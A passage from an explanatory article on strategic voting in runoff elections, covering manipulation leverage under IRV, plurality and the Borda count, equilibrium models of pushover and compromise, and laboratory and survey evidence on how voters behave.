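Walsh improved this method and tested it on elections with up to 128 candidates. Some used random rankings, and others used rankings that tended to agree. Two more sets came from real votes, one by ten teams of scientists ranking 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft and the other by a university hiring committee. In almost every case the program quickly found a successful ballot or proved that none existed. With 128 candidates and 128 other voters ranking at random, the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁶ steps, but the average search took about 159,000 steps and just under three minutes on a desktop computer of the time. The slow cases had many candidates and many voters, and in those a single ballot could rarely change the result.

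Walsh's program, however, takes every other ballot as input. Carrasco and colleagues argue that in a large election the computation hardly matters, since one vote is very unlikely to be decisive in any round and far less likely to be decisive in two. The voter can therefore consider one near-tie at a time, but needs to forecast who will be in it and what would happen after each result. This forecast is harder to make for earlier rounds.

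They also calculated how often a single voter could exploit a near-tie in different rounds of large four-candidate elections, treating every distribution of rankings as equally likely. Such near-ties were less than half as common with four candidates left as with three. They advise ignoring every round except the one that decides who reaches the final. They suspect the same pattern holds with five or more candidates but have not been able to confirm it.

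### How many honest votes is a lie worth?

A voter who wants a better result could bring like-minded neighbours to the polls instead of casting a false ballot. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of a lie by the number of extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot needed to guarantee him a result at least as good as his best false ballot would. A voting rule's "manipulation leverage" is the largest number needed in any electorate of a given size. This measure requires no assumptions about how likely each electorate is or how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

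One of their examples, with 41 voters, works as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
| 10 | B | C | D | A |
| 10 | C | D | A | B |
| 19 | D | C | B | A |

Under IRV, A drops out first, and the A>B>C>D voter's ballot goes to B, who then has 11 votes to C's 10. C drops out next, and D beats B by 30 to 11. If the voter puts C first instead, B drops out after A, and C beats D by 21 to 20, so the voter gets his third choice rather than his last.

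If he votes sincerely and brings up to eight neighbours who do the same, A still drops out first and D still wins. With ten or more, A overtakes B and C, who are left tied at ten votes each. The new ballots stay with A, so they cannot help C in that tie. If C loses it, C's ballots pass to D, and then B's do too. D reaches the final with 40 votes, because all 40 of the other original voters prefer D to A. D's defeat is certain only once he brings 40 neighbours, which gives A 41 votes.

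Forty is n − 1 for an electorate of n = 41, and Berker and colleagues prove that both IRV and the two-round runoff have a leverage of n − 1. It cannot be higher under either rule, because adding n − 1 copies of the voter's honest ballot gives that side n of the 2n − 1 ballots, a majority that elects its favourite. The same 41 voters show that the two-round runoff can reach this limit if B wins the tie with C for second place. C's supporters then have no candidate in the second round, and D wins. One false vote for C would break the tie and elect C, while extra honest votes for A can only carry A into a second round that D wins, until 40 have been added.

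Under the Borda count, two neighbours are enough to put C ahead of D. On sincere ballots D has 90 points and C has 89, and each extra A>B>C>D ballot gives C one point and D none. The voter's third place counts immediately, rather than only after A and B are eliminated.

| Rule | Leverage with n voters and m candidates | With 41 voters and four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 |
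| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 20 |
| IRV and two-round runoff | n − 1 | 40 |

Berker and colleagues also prove that if a rule treats voters equally and lets every candidate win under some set of ballots, it cannot guarantee a leverage below m − 2 for electorates of every size. By this measure, no such rule does better than the Borda count, and the runoffs do worse than plurality.

That nearly reverses the order in Green-Armytage's survey elections, where groups could manipulate the Borda count far more often than IRV. Leverage describes the worst possible electorate, however rarely it occurs. It also rises when honest votes are weak, as the neighbours' votes for A are in the example. A voter deciding whether to misreport needs to know how likely such a near-tie is, which leverage doesn't measure. Leverage is more useful to someone who already expects a near-tie and is choosing between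 casting a false ballot and driving neighbours to the polls.

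## What happens when every voter is strategic

A voter who chooses his ballot based on a forecast treats everyone else's votes as fixed. If the others are making the same calculation, their votes change too, and the forecast may no longer hold. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a combination of votes in which no voter could expect a better result by changing his vote while the others keep theirs.

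That condition alone excludes very little. If all 100 voters in the pushover example vote for W, no single voter can change the result, so none of the 74 who prefer S has a reason to switch. Theorists therefore add further conditions, and their conclusions about runoffs depend heavily on which ones they add.

### Near-ties in a large runoff

In Bouton and Gratton's model of the two-round runoff, every vote has some chance of mattering, because nobody knows how many people will turn out. The number of voters follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, n. Each voter's preferences come independently from a known distribution that covers all six rankings of the three candidates and every strength of preference. If there is a second round, either finalist may win it.

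Let X be the candidate whom voters expect to lead the first round, S the opponent more likely to beat him in a second round, and W the weaker opponent. Two near-ties matter most to X's supporters. If X is one vote short of a majority, another vote for him avoids a second round that he could lose. If S and W are almost tied for second place, a vote for one of them can decide which faces X.

The probability of each near-tie falls roughly as e^(−mn), where the rate m depends on the expected vote shares x, s and w. As long as X's lead is not too large, the rates are

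$$m_{\text{majority}}=1-2\sqrt{x(1-x)},\qquad m_{\text{second place}}=\left(\sqrt{s}-\sqrt{w}\right)^2.$$

The first rate is zero when X's expected vote share is exactly half, and the second is zero when S and W have equal expected shares. In a large electorate, even a small difference between the rates makes one near-tie far more likely than the other, so voters can ignore the less likely one unless the more likely one leaves them indifferent.

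### Two candidates take all the votes

Suppose everyone expects only X and S to get votes. One of them will then almost certainly win a majority, and a vote for W has no effect. Everyone therefore votes for whichever of X and S they prefer, to avoid a risky second round, and only those two get votes, as expected.

The argument works for any pair of candidates, so there are three such equilibria whatever the voters' preferences. In the pushover example, 45 voters rank X>S>W, 15 S>X>W, 14 S>W>X and 26 W>S>X. If we add a few voters with the two missing rankings, the equilibria are roughly as follows.

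| Candidates expected to get votes | First round | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| X and S | S 55, X 45 | S |
| S and W | S 74, W 26 | S |
| X and W | X 60, W 40 | X |

In the last row S gets no votes, although he is the Condorcet winner. His supporters split between X and W because each expects the others to do so. X wins, as he would after a successful pushover, but none of X's supporters misreported their preferences.

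A few voters who stay loyal to their favourite do not upset this kind of equilibrium. In one of Bouton and Gratton's examples, X would get 60 per cent of the vote and S 40 per cent, though a tenth of voters like W best. If that tenth votes for W, the expected shares are 55 per cent for X, 35 for S and 10 for W. A single vote is still most likely to matter by deciding whether X gets a majority, so W's supporters do better if they switch back to X or S.

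These results contradict the French political scientist Maurice Duverger's well-known claim that plurality voting favours two parties while a second ballot favours several. They don't show that voters will settle on the wrong pair of candidates. Bouton and Gratton note that Messner and Polborn (2007), who assume that groups can coordinate, find that a Condorcet winner is the only possible winner. The bad equilibrium arises only if voters can't coordinate, or if they all rely on something misleading, such as an old poll.

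### Three candidates with votes

Some electorates also have an equilibrium in which all three candidates get votes. Bouton and Gratton prove that in every such equilibrium, everyone who prefers X to the expected runner-up votes for X, and some, but not all, of W's supporters compromise by voting for S. In their example, W is the runner-up.

| Share of voters | True ranking | First-round vote |
|---|---|---|
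| 16% | X>S>W | X |
| 9% | X>W>S | X |
| 20% | S>X>W | X |
| 15% | S>W>X | S |
| 10% | W>X>S | W |
| 30% | W>S>X | W (26%) or S (4%) |

The expected shares are 45 per cent for X, 36 for W and 19 for S. The rate is 0.005 for the majority near-tie and 0.027 for the tie between S and W, so even with 1,000 voters the majority near-tie is more than a billion times as likely. The 20 per cent who rank S>X>W therefore vote for X, to help him win outright and avoid a second round against W, their last choice.

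Voters who prefer W to X want to deny X his majority, and a vote for S does that as well as a vote for W. They choose between the two by asking whom they would like to see in the second round against X. For a W>S>X voter, let b again be the value of his second choice on a scale from 0 to 1. If S would beat X with probability p_S and W would beat him with probability p_W, the voter should choose S when

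$$b>\frac{p_W}{p_S}.$$

For instance, with chances of 0.8 and 0.6, a voter compromises if b is above 0.75. In the example, 4 per cent of the electorate like S enough to compromise.

Despite the compromises, S finishes last in the first round, even though he would beat X by 65 to 35 and W by 51 to 49 head to head. More than half of his supporters deserted him to stop W, and the compromisers from W's side are too few to replace them. W is expected to win the second round by 55 to 45.

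### When can everyone vote sincerely?

Fully sincere voting is never an equilibrium in this model. If the majority near-tie is most likely, supporters of the third-placed candidate who prefer X to the runner-up should vote for X. Some of these voters always exist because every ranking is present. If the tie for second place is most likely, a vote for X is wasted, so X's supporters should vote for S or W.

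Bouton reached a different answer in *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* (2012, final version 2013), using a model with fewer kinds of voter. A majority is divided between A and B and likes C least, while C's supporters are indifferent between A and B. With 30 per cent for A, 26 for B and 44 for C, sincere voting is an equilibrium. A and B are close enough in the race for second place that each side of the majority votes for its own candidate. C's supporters have no reason to vote for A or B, because they don't mind which of the two wins and C would very probably lose to either.

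If A has 38 per cent and B 18, B's supporters no longer vote sincerely. B is so far behind that their votes are more likely to matter by giving A an outright majority than by helping B advance. They vote for A to avoid the small risk that C wins the second round.

Bouton's version also covers runoffs in which a candidate can win the first round with less than half of the votes. This can stop voters from compromising when they most need to. Suppose the threshold is 40 per cent, and C is expected to get 41 per cent, A 30 and B 29. A vote for either A or B raises the number of votes C needs to reach 40 per cent, so B's supporters can help force a second round while still voting for B. When all of A's and B's supporters reason this way, C wins in the first round, even though C would lose to either rival head-to-head.

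Bouton calls this the Ortega effect, after Nicaragua's 2006 presidential election. To win without a runoff, a candidate needed 40 per cent of the vote, or 35 per cent and a five-point lead. Polls had indicated that Daniel Ortega would win if the right stayed divided. The right did stay divided, and Ortega won with 38 per cent against 28.3 and 27.1 for two right-wing rivals. In the model, it is individually rational for right-wing voters to stay divided, but stubbornness or a poor opinion of the other right-wing candidate would have led them to vote the same way.

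### Why pushover disappears

Sincere votes in the pushover example would give X 45 per cent, S 29 and W 26. As the electorate grows, the probability of a tie between S and W falls exponentially at a rate of 0.0008, and the probability of a near-tie over X's majority falls at a rate of 0.005. In a large electorate, X's supporters should therefore consider only whom he will face. Voters who want him to face W should vote for W, and those who would rather he faced S should vote for S. Nobody should vote for X, so he gets no votes and cannot lead the first round.

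Pushover can persist only if some of X's supporters vote for a rival while others vote for him. Both choices make sense only if the two near-ties are about equally likely. Bouton and Gratton give expected vote shares at which this happens: 28 per cent for W, 24.451 for S and 47.549 for X. If a quarter of a percentage point moves between S and X, the near-ties are no longer about equally likely.

| W | S | X | Rate, second-place tie | Rate, X's majority | Best vote for those who want X to face W |
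|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 24.2% | 47.8% | 0.00138 | 0.00097 | X |
| 28% | 24.451% | 47.549% | 0.00120 | 0.00120 | X or W |
| 28% | 24.7% | 47.3% | 0.00103 | 0.00146 | W |

With 100,000 voters, the likelier near-tie in each of the first and last rows is more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as the other near-tie in that row. In the first row, all the lenders would return to X, and in the last row, X's remaining supporters would join the lenders. Voters could never learn which row they were in from a poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three points.

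Bouton and Gratton therefore reject this equilibrium. They accept only strictly perfect equilibria, a condition Akira Okada proposed in 1981. In their setting, an equilibrium is strictly perfect if any small enough change in the expected vote shares leaves the best vote unchanged for all but a negligible fraction of voters. Two-candidate equilibria meet this condition because the most likely near-ties remain the most likely when the shares change slightly.

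### Does the proof carry over to real elections?

Requiring robustness to small errors seems reasonable, and Bouton and Gratton point out that milder conditions exclude almost nothing in voting games. But the condition is so powerful here because the model also assumes that voters know the exact distribution of preferences, so the result differs from the expected shares only through random variation in the draw of voters. A quarter of a point can therefore change the odds enormously.

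Real forecasts can be off by several points, which changes the calculation. Suppose X is expected to trail the other two combined by ten points, with a standard error of six, and S to lead W by three, with a standard error of three. The second-place tie is then only about five times as likely as the near-tie over X's majority, however many people vote. This ratio changes gradually as the polls move. The X supporters who most dislike S might vote for W while the rest stayed with X, and no exact balance would be needed. Bouton and Gratton exclude this kind of uncertainty, so their proof doesn't settle whether pushover could still occur with it.

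The supplement to *Majority runoff elections* (2015) relaxes the assumption of a fixed chance of an upset, letting that chance shrink towards zero as the electorate grows. Pushover and fully sincere voting still fail as equilibria, and at least two of the two-candidate equilibria remain. The equilibrium with W as runner-up can disappear if too few voters prefer W to X. If the second round draws an entirely new set of voters with the same range of preferences, that equilibrium requires just under 7 per cent of voters to prefer W to X.

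Removing the risk of losing the second round altogether makes a bigger difference. Bouton considers a runoff in which the same people vote in both rounds and their preferences stay fixed. If X is one vote short of a majority and all the other votes are for S, X is certain not to lose the second round, so his voters can safely vote for a third candidate whom they like better. At thresholds of 50 per cent or more, the two-candidate equilibria disappear.

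Partisan voters, who support their favourite whatever the others do, can make pushover possible again. In Bouton and Gratton's example, 41 per cent of voters rank X first, 30 per cent S and 29 per cent W. Majority preferences form a cycle: S beats X by 53 to 47, X beats W, and W beats S. If everyone votes sincerely, X meets S in the runoff and probably loses. If 11 per cent of each group instead vote strategically for whichever of S and W they prefer, X falls to 36.5 per cent, while W rises to 32.1 and S to 31.4. S is then eliminated, and X is expected to beat W.

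The partisans solve X's coordination problem, because they keep voting for him while every strategic supporter leaves. He must still lead the first round, which takes more than a third of the votes. If g is his share of first choices and λ the proportion of voters who are strategic, this requires

$$(1-\lambda)\,g>\tfrac13.$$

A candidate whose share of first choices, g, is above one half does not need pushover, so pushover requires the share of strategic voters, λ, to be below a third. Bouton and Gratton cite two estimates above that limit, 34 to 39 per cent and 63 to 85 per cent. Another estimate they cite, about 10 per cent, is only a lower bound. If λ were 10 per cent, pushover would require X to have 37 per cent of first choices, which is fairly common in a three-way race. The case against pushover in equilibrium therefore depends partly on how many voters are strategic.

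The model without partisans also wrongly predicts that a first-round leader, X, who falls short of a majority will lose the runoff. Everyone who prefers X to the runner-up already votes for X in the first round, so X cannot gain votes in the second. But in American runoffs, the first-round leader wins about 70 per cent of the time. Bouton and Gratton acknowledge the problem and show that adding partisans can solve it. In an example where 70 per cent of voters are partisan, X rises from 44.3 per cent in the first round to 52 per cent in the second, as sincere supporters of S switch to X.

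### Small bodies that have not settled down

In equilibrium, every voter has allowed for how the others will vote, but a real committee may be far from equilibrium. Suppose 100 members are about to vote in a two-round runoff, and a straw poll shows X on 45, S on 29 and W on 26. If the other two camps intend to vote as they said, the best reply for X's camp is to have between four and 15 of its members vote for W in the first round. W's supporters could defeat this plan by compromising, but only if they anticipate it.

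Bouton and Gratton accept that voters in small committees may have the precise information that pushover needs. Such committees may also have a whip who can tell particular members how to vote, whereas voters in the model act individually. In the model, voters stay with the leader mainly because he might win outright, but the Conservative Party's ballots of MPs only choose two finalists, so further votes do nothing for a leader whose place is already safe, as Boris Johnson's was in 2019.

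### Removing one candidate at a time

Strategic voters fare much better under the exhaustive ballot if it removes only one candidate at a time. Bag, Sabourian and Winter proved that such voters then elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, in *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (2007), revised and published in 2009 as *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency*. The paper calls this procedure "weakest link" voting and uses "exhaustive ballot" only for a version that stops as soon as someone has a majority.

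An example from the paper, with the candidates renamed, has three voters.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | B | D |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | D | C | B | A |

C beats every rival by two votes to one, but nobody ranks C first. If all three voters vote sincerely, C gets no votes and is eliminated in the first round.

Strategic voters reason backward from the last round, where two candidates remain and everyone votes sincerely. In that round, C would beat anyone, B would beat A or D, and A would beat D. If A, B and D are left in the round before, B wins the final if he survives, and A wins if he doesn't. Voters 2 and 3 prefer B to A, so both vote for B to keep him in. The same reasoning applies to every round in which C is still present.

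| Candidates left | Winner if C drops out now | Winner if C survives | Voters who want C to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | C | 1 and 3 |
| A, C, D | A | C | 2 and 3 |
| B, C, D | B | C | 1 and 3 |
| A, B, C, D | B | C | 1 and 3 |

In the first round, then, voters 1 and 3 both compromise on C. Voter 1 may prefer A, but he can see that A cannot win and that his vote matters only if it decides between B and C. Voting for C weakly dominates his other options, meaning that it is never worse for him than voting for anyone else and is sometimes better.

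The general proof repeats this step. Suppose a Condorcet winner always wins once j candidates are left. If he survives a round with j + 1 candidates, he therefore wins the election. If he is eliminated, some other candidate will win, and a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to that candidate. For every member of this majority, voting for the Condorcet winner weakly dominates voting for anyone else, so he gets more than half of the votes and cannot be last. Since he wins when two candidates are left, he also wins with three, four or any larger number.

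In the compromise example, L would lose the final to either R or C, so his 35 supporters should all vote for C in the first round. C then has at least 60 votes. Under IRV, by contrast, sincere voting by all 100 voters is an equilibrium if the only requirements are that no single voter can gain by switching and that nobody casts a weakly dominated ballot. C is eliminated with 25 first places to L's 35, and no single voter can close that gap. Bag and colleagues prove that IRV and the other standard single-ballot rules can fail to elect a Condorcet winner in this way. Voters who must submit everything at once can't settle the later rounds before deciding how to vote in the earlier ones.

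Peress (2008), in *Selecting the Condorcet Winner*, came to much the same conclusion about runoffs in several stages and about the single transferable vote.

### Why a majority must not end the count

Stopping the count when a candidate has a majority does more than save time, as the pushover example shows. Without this rule, W cannot win, because he would lose a final to either rival. The first round therefore decides only whether S reaches the final, where he would beat X, so the 55 voters who prefer S to X all vote for S. However many of X's supporters vote for W, they cannot eliminate S.

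If a first-round majority ends the election, W could win with 51 votes in that round, so voting for him is no longer weakly dominated for his 26 supporters. Suppose they stay with him and nine of X's supporters join them. X then has 36 votes, W 35 and S 29, so S drops out and X wins the final by 60 to 40. No single voter can prevent this, so pushover is an equilibrium by Bag and colleagues' standard, though it would fail Bouton and Gratton's stricter test.

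The argument also fails when several candidates are removed at once. If the Condorcet winner is removed with another candidate, the eventual winner depends on who that other candidate is, and voters may use their votes to influence that instead of saving the Condorcet winner. In Bag and colleagues' most striking example, two voters rank a>b>c>d>e>f, two b>c>a>e>d>f and one c>a>b>d>e>f. In the first round of a two-round runoff, three vote for d and two for e. Ties favour e and then d, so no single voter can change which two reach the final. Candidate d wins, although all five voters prefer a, b and c to d.

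The theorem also covers many other rules that hold a new vote each round and remove one candidate, as long as any majority can protect a candidate simply by ranking him first. On Smith's three-candidate scale, which gives t points for a second place, this condition holds for t up to one half. That range includes elimination by first places and by Borda points, but not the Coombs rule, where t = 1. Under Coombs, if 49 of 100 voters put S last and his 51 defenders split their last places 26 to 25 between his rivals, S is eliminated. To save him, his defenders have to agree on whom to put last, which is the coordination problem that the theorem was meant to remove.

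### What the voters have to know

Bag and colleagues assume that all voters know one another's rankings, including how every possible final would end. L's supporters give up on L because they are certain he would lose. If they thought he had a fair chance against R, many would sensibly vote for him, and C could still drop out first.

The proof also assumes that votes in later rounds depend only on which candidates are left. Otherwise the winner after C's elimination could depend on how people had voted earlier, and a voter might care more about that effect than about saving C. Bag and colleagues defend the assumption by supposing that voters prefer simpler strategies when these serve them just as well. The assumption is unnecessary if officials announce only who has dropped out, but most real exhaustive ballots publish the totals. Guaranteeing that an equilibrium exists also requires at least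 2k − 1 voters for k candidates, which is a problem only in very small committees.

Without a Condorcet winner, the guarantee is only that the winner comes from the top cycle, the Smith set described earlier. That set can be large, and with four or more candidates it may include someone whom every voter likes less than the same rival.

Bag and colleagues mention the Conservative Party's leadership contests as a rough example of their procedure. But the party's members decide the last round, so MPs have to vote according to how they expect the members to vote. A candidate who would beat every rival among MPs can still lose the final. If MPs expect this, the majority who prefer him have no reason to rally to him in the earlier ballots.

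## What voters do in experiments and elections

Models of strategic voting assume that voters can work out what their ballots will do. Elections seldom show whether this is true, because researchers can't observe voters' true rankings of the candidates or their forecasts of how others will vote. In laboratory experiments, researchers solve this by paying participants according to who wins, which fixes their preferences, and by controlling what they know about the other votes.

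### A task with known answers

Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, had 104 people in Quebec City and Montreal vote 24 times each, half the time under IRV and half under the Borda count. In each election, the participant voted alongside three computerised voters, whose full ballots appeared on screen beforehand. One election, drawn at random, determined participants' pay, which was $40 if A won, $30 for B, $20 for C and, when there was a fourth candidate, $10 for D. Everyone first had to pass a test on how the voting rule worked.

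In one task the computerised ballots were B>C>A, C>A>B and C>B>A. A participant, whose true order was A>B>C, had six possible ballots:

| Participant's IRV ballot | Out first | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C (sincere) | A or B, by lot | B 25%, C 75% | $22.50 |
| A>C>B | A or B, by lot | C 100% | $20 |
| B>A>C or B>C>A | A | B 50%, C 50% | $25 |
| C>A>B or C>B>A | none, C has a majority | C 100% | $20 |

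A cannot win, so a participant's best option is to compromise by putting B first. At the first attempt, 49 per cent did so, compared with the third expected if participants chose ballots at random. Another 18 per cent voted sincerely, and the rest cast a ballot that guaranteed victory for C, their last choice.

The six tasks called for different tactics. In some, the sincere ballot was best under IRV, and in some, burying helped under the Borda count. First attempts across all six tasks divided as follows. The categories overlap because a sincere or lifted ballot is sometimes also the best one.

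| Type of ballot | IRV | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Best available | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Sincere | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| "Lifting": first and second choices swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| "Conforming": closest to the other three ballots | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Participants found the best ballot less often under IRV, which fits reformers' frequent argument that IRV is too complicated to manipulate. But they did not simply vote honestly instead, as these reformers expect. Only 43 per cent of IRV ballots were best, sincere or both, and most of the others were insincere without helping the voter.

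### The lifting habit

The most common mistake was to move the second choice above the first. Dellis and Kröger call this lifting and note that it resembles compromise under plurality voting. The participants may have done this out of habit, since Canadians vote under plurality in national and provincial elections.

Participants hardly adjusted their use of lifting to the situation. Under IRV, an average of 34 per cent lifted in the three tasks where it was a best reply, compared with 43 per cent in the three where it was a mistake. For instance, when the other ballots were B>A>C, C>A>B and C>A>B, the sincere ballot was the only best one under both IRV and the Borda count. It was cast by 55 per cent of participants under the Borda count but by 22 per cent under IRV, barely more than the one in six expected from random choice. Another 36 per cent lifted under IRV.

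A broader comparison gives the same result. Under IRV, participants cast a best ballot 35.4 per cent of the time, and they cast the same ballots 34.4 per cent of the time in tasks where those ballots were not best. Under the Borda count, the figures were 49.2 and 20.4 per cent. Many of the successful compromises under IRV were therefore probably due to luck.

Practice helped little. Participants did each task twice in a row and saw the result in between. They changed their IRV ballots 47 per cent of the time at the second attempt, yet the share of best ballots rose only from 35.4 to 38.8 per cent. Of those who found a best ballot the first time, 61.5 per cent kept it under IRV and 91.9 per cent under the Borda count. Only two of the 104 participants cast a best ballot in all twelve first attempts. Participants spent an average of 170 seconds on each IRV ballot and 81 on each Borda ballot.

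Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because mistakes were also cheaper under IRV. One can calculate the expected payoffs in the three-candidate tasks from the ballots shown:

| The other three ballots | Rule | Best ballot | Sincere ballot | Lifted ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B>C>A, C>A>B, C>B>A | IRV | $25 | $22.50 | $25 |
| | Borda | $25 | $20 | $25 |
| B>A>C, B>A>C, C>A>B | IRV | $32.50 | $32.50 | $30 |
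| | Borda | $40 | $35 | $30 |
| B>A>C, C>A>B, C>A>B | IRV | $27.50 | $27.50 | $25 |
| | Borda | $40 | $40 | $30 |

In the last two tasks, a participant who lifted gave up $2.50 under IRV and $10 under the Borda count, so someone who had narrowed the choice to two ballots had less reason to keep thinking under IRV. Dellis and Kröger partly address this difference in incentives with a statistical model that accounts for each ballot's expected payoff. In that model, IRV still reduces the share of best ballots by 11 percentage points and raises lifting by six points.

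Some participants may have voted sincerely because they objected to lying. Under IRV, participants who said in a questionnaire that lying can be acceptable cast fewer sincere ballots than those who said it is never acceptable.

If voters in a real election lifted this often, they could change the result without calculating anything. In the compromise example, 40 voters rank R>C>L, 35 L>C>R, 15 C>R>L and ten C>L>R. If 40 per cent of each group swap their top two, C has 45 first places, R 30 and L 25, so L drops out and C wins easily. Any share above two in fifteen is enough, because three-quarters of the electorate rank C second and only a quarter rank him first. But the laboratory percentage can't be assumed to hold in elections, because the participants saw three complete ballots, knew that their own could change the result, and had no attachment to candidates who were only colours on a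 screen.

### Five candidates on a line

In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (2009, final version 2010), Blais, Laslier and colleagues studied larger electorates made up entirely of people. They ran 23 sessions in Lille, Montreal and Paris with 734 participants, in groups of about 21 or 63. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant drew a position on the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. Groups voted four times in a row under the same rule and saw the results after each vote, so they could learn which candidates were strong.

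The candidate at 10, C, was the Condorcet winner. His success depended heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Elections | Won by C |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 45 |
| Two-round runoff | 92 | 51 |
| Approval voting | 24 | 19 |
| IRV | 16 | 0 |

C never won under IRV because voters ranked the candidates sincerely. In a group of 21, each candidate starts with about four first places. The two extremists are eliminated first, and their ballots pass to the neighboring moderates, B and D, at positions 6 and 14. B and D then have about 8.5 votes each, while C still has about four, so C is eliminated next.

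In each of the 16 elections, at least 12 of the 21 participants were closer to C than to whichever moderate won, so they could have compromised and elected C by ranking him first. Each group voted four times in a row with the same members, but none elected C this way.

Blais and colleagues conclude that people vote sincerely under IRV, because participants ranked about nine in ten pairs of candidates in the true order. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, and a voter who swaps his first and second choices reverses only one of them. If every participant had lifted on every ballot, nine in ten pairs would still have been in the true order. Participants actually reversed 300 pairs on about 336 ballots, or nearly one per ballot. Dellis and Kröger observe that this also fits the lifting habit. The same total could come from a few confused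 voters among many honest ones, so it isn't enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

Under the rules where participants named one candidate, Blais and colleagues could compare each vote with a prediction. The strategic prediction was the vote that would earn the participant the most money, assuming he correctly foresaw the others' votes, apart from a small chance of one stray vote.

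| Votes predicted correctly | 1st election | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, sincere voting | 69% | 55% | 49% | 45% |
| Plurality, strategic voting | – | 64% | 75% | 87% |
| Two-round runoff, sincere voting | 74% | 61% | 58% | 55% |

Participants learned to compromise under plurality within a few elections. In the two-round runoff they abandoned their favourites nearly as often, but the strategic model predicted their votes poorly. Their votes better fitted a simpler rule of choosing whichever of the three leading candidates was closest to them.

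The difference matters for a voter at position 7, who earned 19 euros if B won, 17 if C did and 13 if D did. C would win any second round he reached, while B and D would be evenly matched, so a second round between B and D was worth 16 euros on average. The voter should therefore have supported C in the first round. But 80 per cent of participants at 7, and at 13 on the other side, voted for the nearest moderate instead. They had deserted hopeless candidates elsewhere in the experiment, but few gave up one with a good chance of reaching the second round. L's supporters have to make the same compromise in the R, L and C example, though here it gained the voter only one euro on average.

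This shortcut hurts the centrist, C. Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues (2010), in *The Mechanical and Psychological Effects of Electoral Systems*, took the ballots from the plurality elections in these experiments and counted them as if a second round had followed. C would have won 71 per cent of the time, well above his actual record in two-round elections. In the two-round elections, three candidates stayed in contention, and supporters of the extremists moved to the moderate on their own side. Under plurality only two candidates stayed in contention, and when one of them was C, supporters of the extremists who had no viable moderate on their side moved to him.

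*Patterns of strategic voting in run-off elections*, a later experimental study by Blais, Laslier and Van Der Straeten, sorted first-round choices by the reasoning they required. Participants often voted strategically when a candidate might win an outright majority in the first round, but seldom when they had to reason back from the second. The first finding gives some support to equilibrium models in which voters focus on a possible first-round majority. The second makes it harder to apply to real voters the proof that strategic voters elect the Condorcet winner under an exhaustive ballot, because the proof assumes that voters reason back through every round.

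Pushover demands the same backward reasoning, and it also asks people to vote for somebody they dislike.

### Too much coordination

Participants in these experiments knew exactly how preferences were distributed. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Gallego and colleagues (2019) object that real voters do not, and that uncertainty about the second round gives voters their reason to coordinate in the first. In their experiment, the computer drew each participant's preferences independently, so the sizes of the groups varied between elections. On average, a majority was divided between A and B and liked C least, as in Bouton's model.

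Under plurality, A's and B's supporters have to unite or risk electing C. With a runoff, they can often split safely in the first round, since whichever candidate advances can collect the other's votes in the second. Duverger expected runoffs to encourage sincere voting for this reason. But Bouton and colleagues found about as much coordination on two candidates under the runoff as under plurality, even in elections where sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff. They attribute part of this coordination to voters irrationally paying too much attention to the first round.

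So some participants compromised when they didn't need to. This resembles lifting under IRV, although the two experiments measured it differently. It is also consistent with Blais and colleagues, whose participants faced five candidates in two-round elections and settled on three. In both experiments, voters abandoned trailing candidates whom the second-round rule was supposed to protect.

Voters behaved so similarly under the two rules that the winners and average payoffs were also similar. The runoff added the expense of a second round, which took place often and frequently confirmed the first-round leader. Bouton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which spent $13 million in 2013 on a runoff for public advocate, an office with an annual budget of $2.3 million.

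Results from real elections are less consistent. Bouton and colleagues cite two studies that compare towns just above and just below the population at which the law requires a runoff. In Brazil, Thomas Fujiwara found that the runoff reduced the combined vote share of the top two candidates, as Duverger would expect. In Italy, Massimo Bordignon and coauthors found no effect. These comparisons avoid the laboratory's artificial setting, but vote shares alone cannot show how many voters deserted their favourite candidate.

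### What surveys can detect

Surveys can ask people whom they prefer, but researchers have to infer why a respondent voted for someone else. To identify a compromise vote, they need to know the respondent's favourite, his vote and his view of each candidate's chances. To identify a pushover vote, they must also establish that he thought his favourite was safe in the first round, would lose to one rival in the second and would beat another, and that he voted for the weaker rival.

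Most surveys do not ask enough questions to identify strategic votes directly. Blais and Gschwend (2010) use surveys from many countries and start with voters who deserted the party they prefer. They separate out those who liked another party's leader better and treat most of the remaining desertion as strategic. They acknowledge that they cannot remove people who voted for a well-liked local candidate, but they expect that group to be small.

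Local candidates matter a lot in France, where prominent politicians often hold several offices at once. Before the 2007 legislative elections, pollsters asked French voters to rate every candidate in their constituency from 0 to 10, then to estimate each one's chances of reaching the second round and of winning the seat. Few of the voters who deserted their preferred party did so for strategic reasons in the narrow sense. Many more knew and valued a sitting politician from another party, or had changed their minds after the presidential election a few weeks earlier. If the pollsters had asked only about party preference, many of these people would have looked like compromisers.

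The best-known suspected case of pushover is the French presidential election of 2002. Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front beat the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, to second place by about 0.7 percentage points. Jacques Chirac then won the second round with 82 per cent of the vote. Le Pen was an ideal opponent for Chirac, and very few Chirac supporters would have had to vote for Le Pen to put him in the second round. Bouton and Gratton mention claims that this happened, but report that André Blais looked for pushover in survey data and found only other strategic voting.

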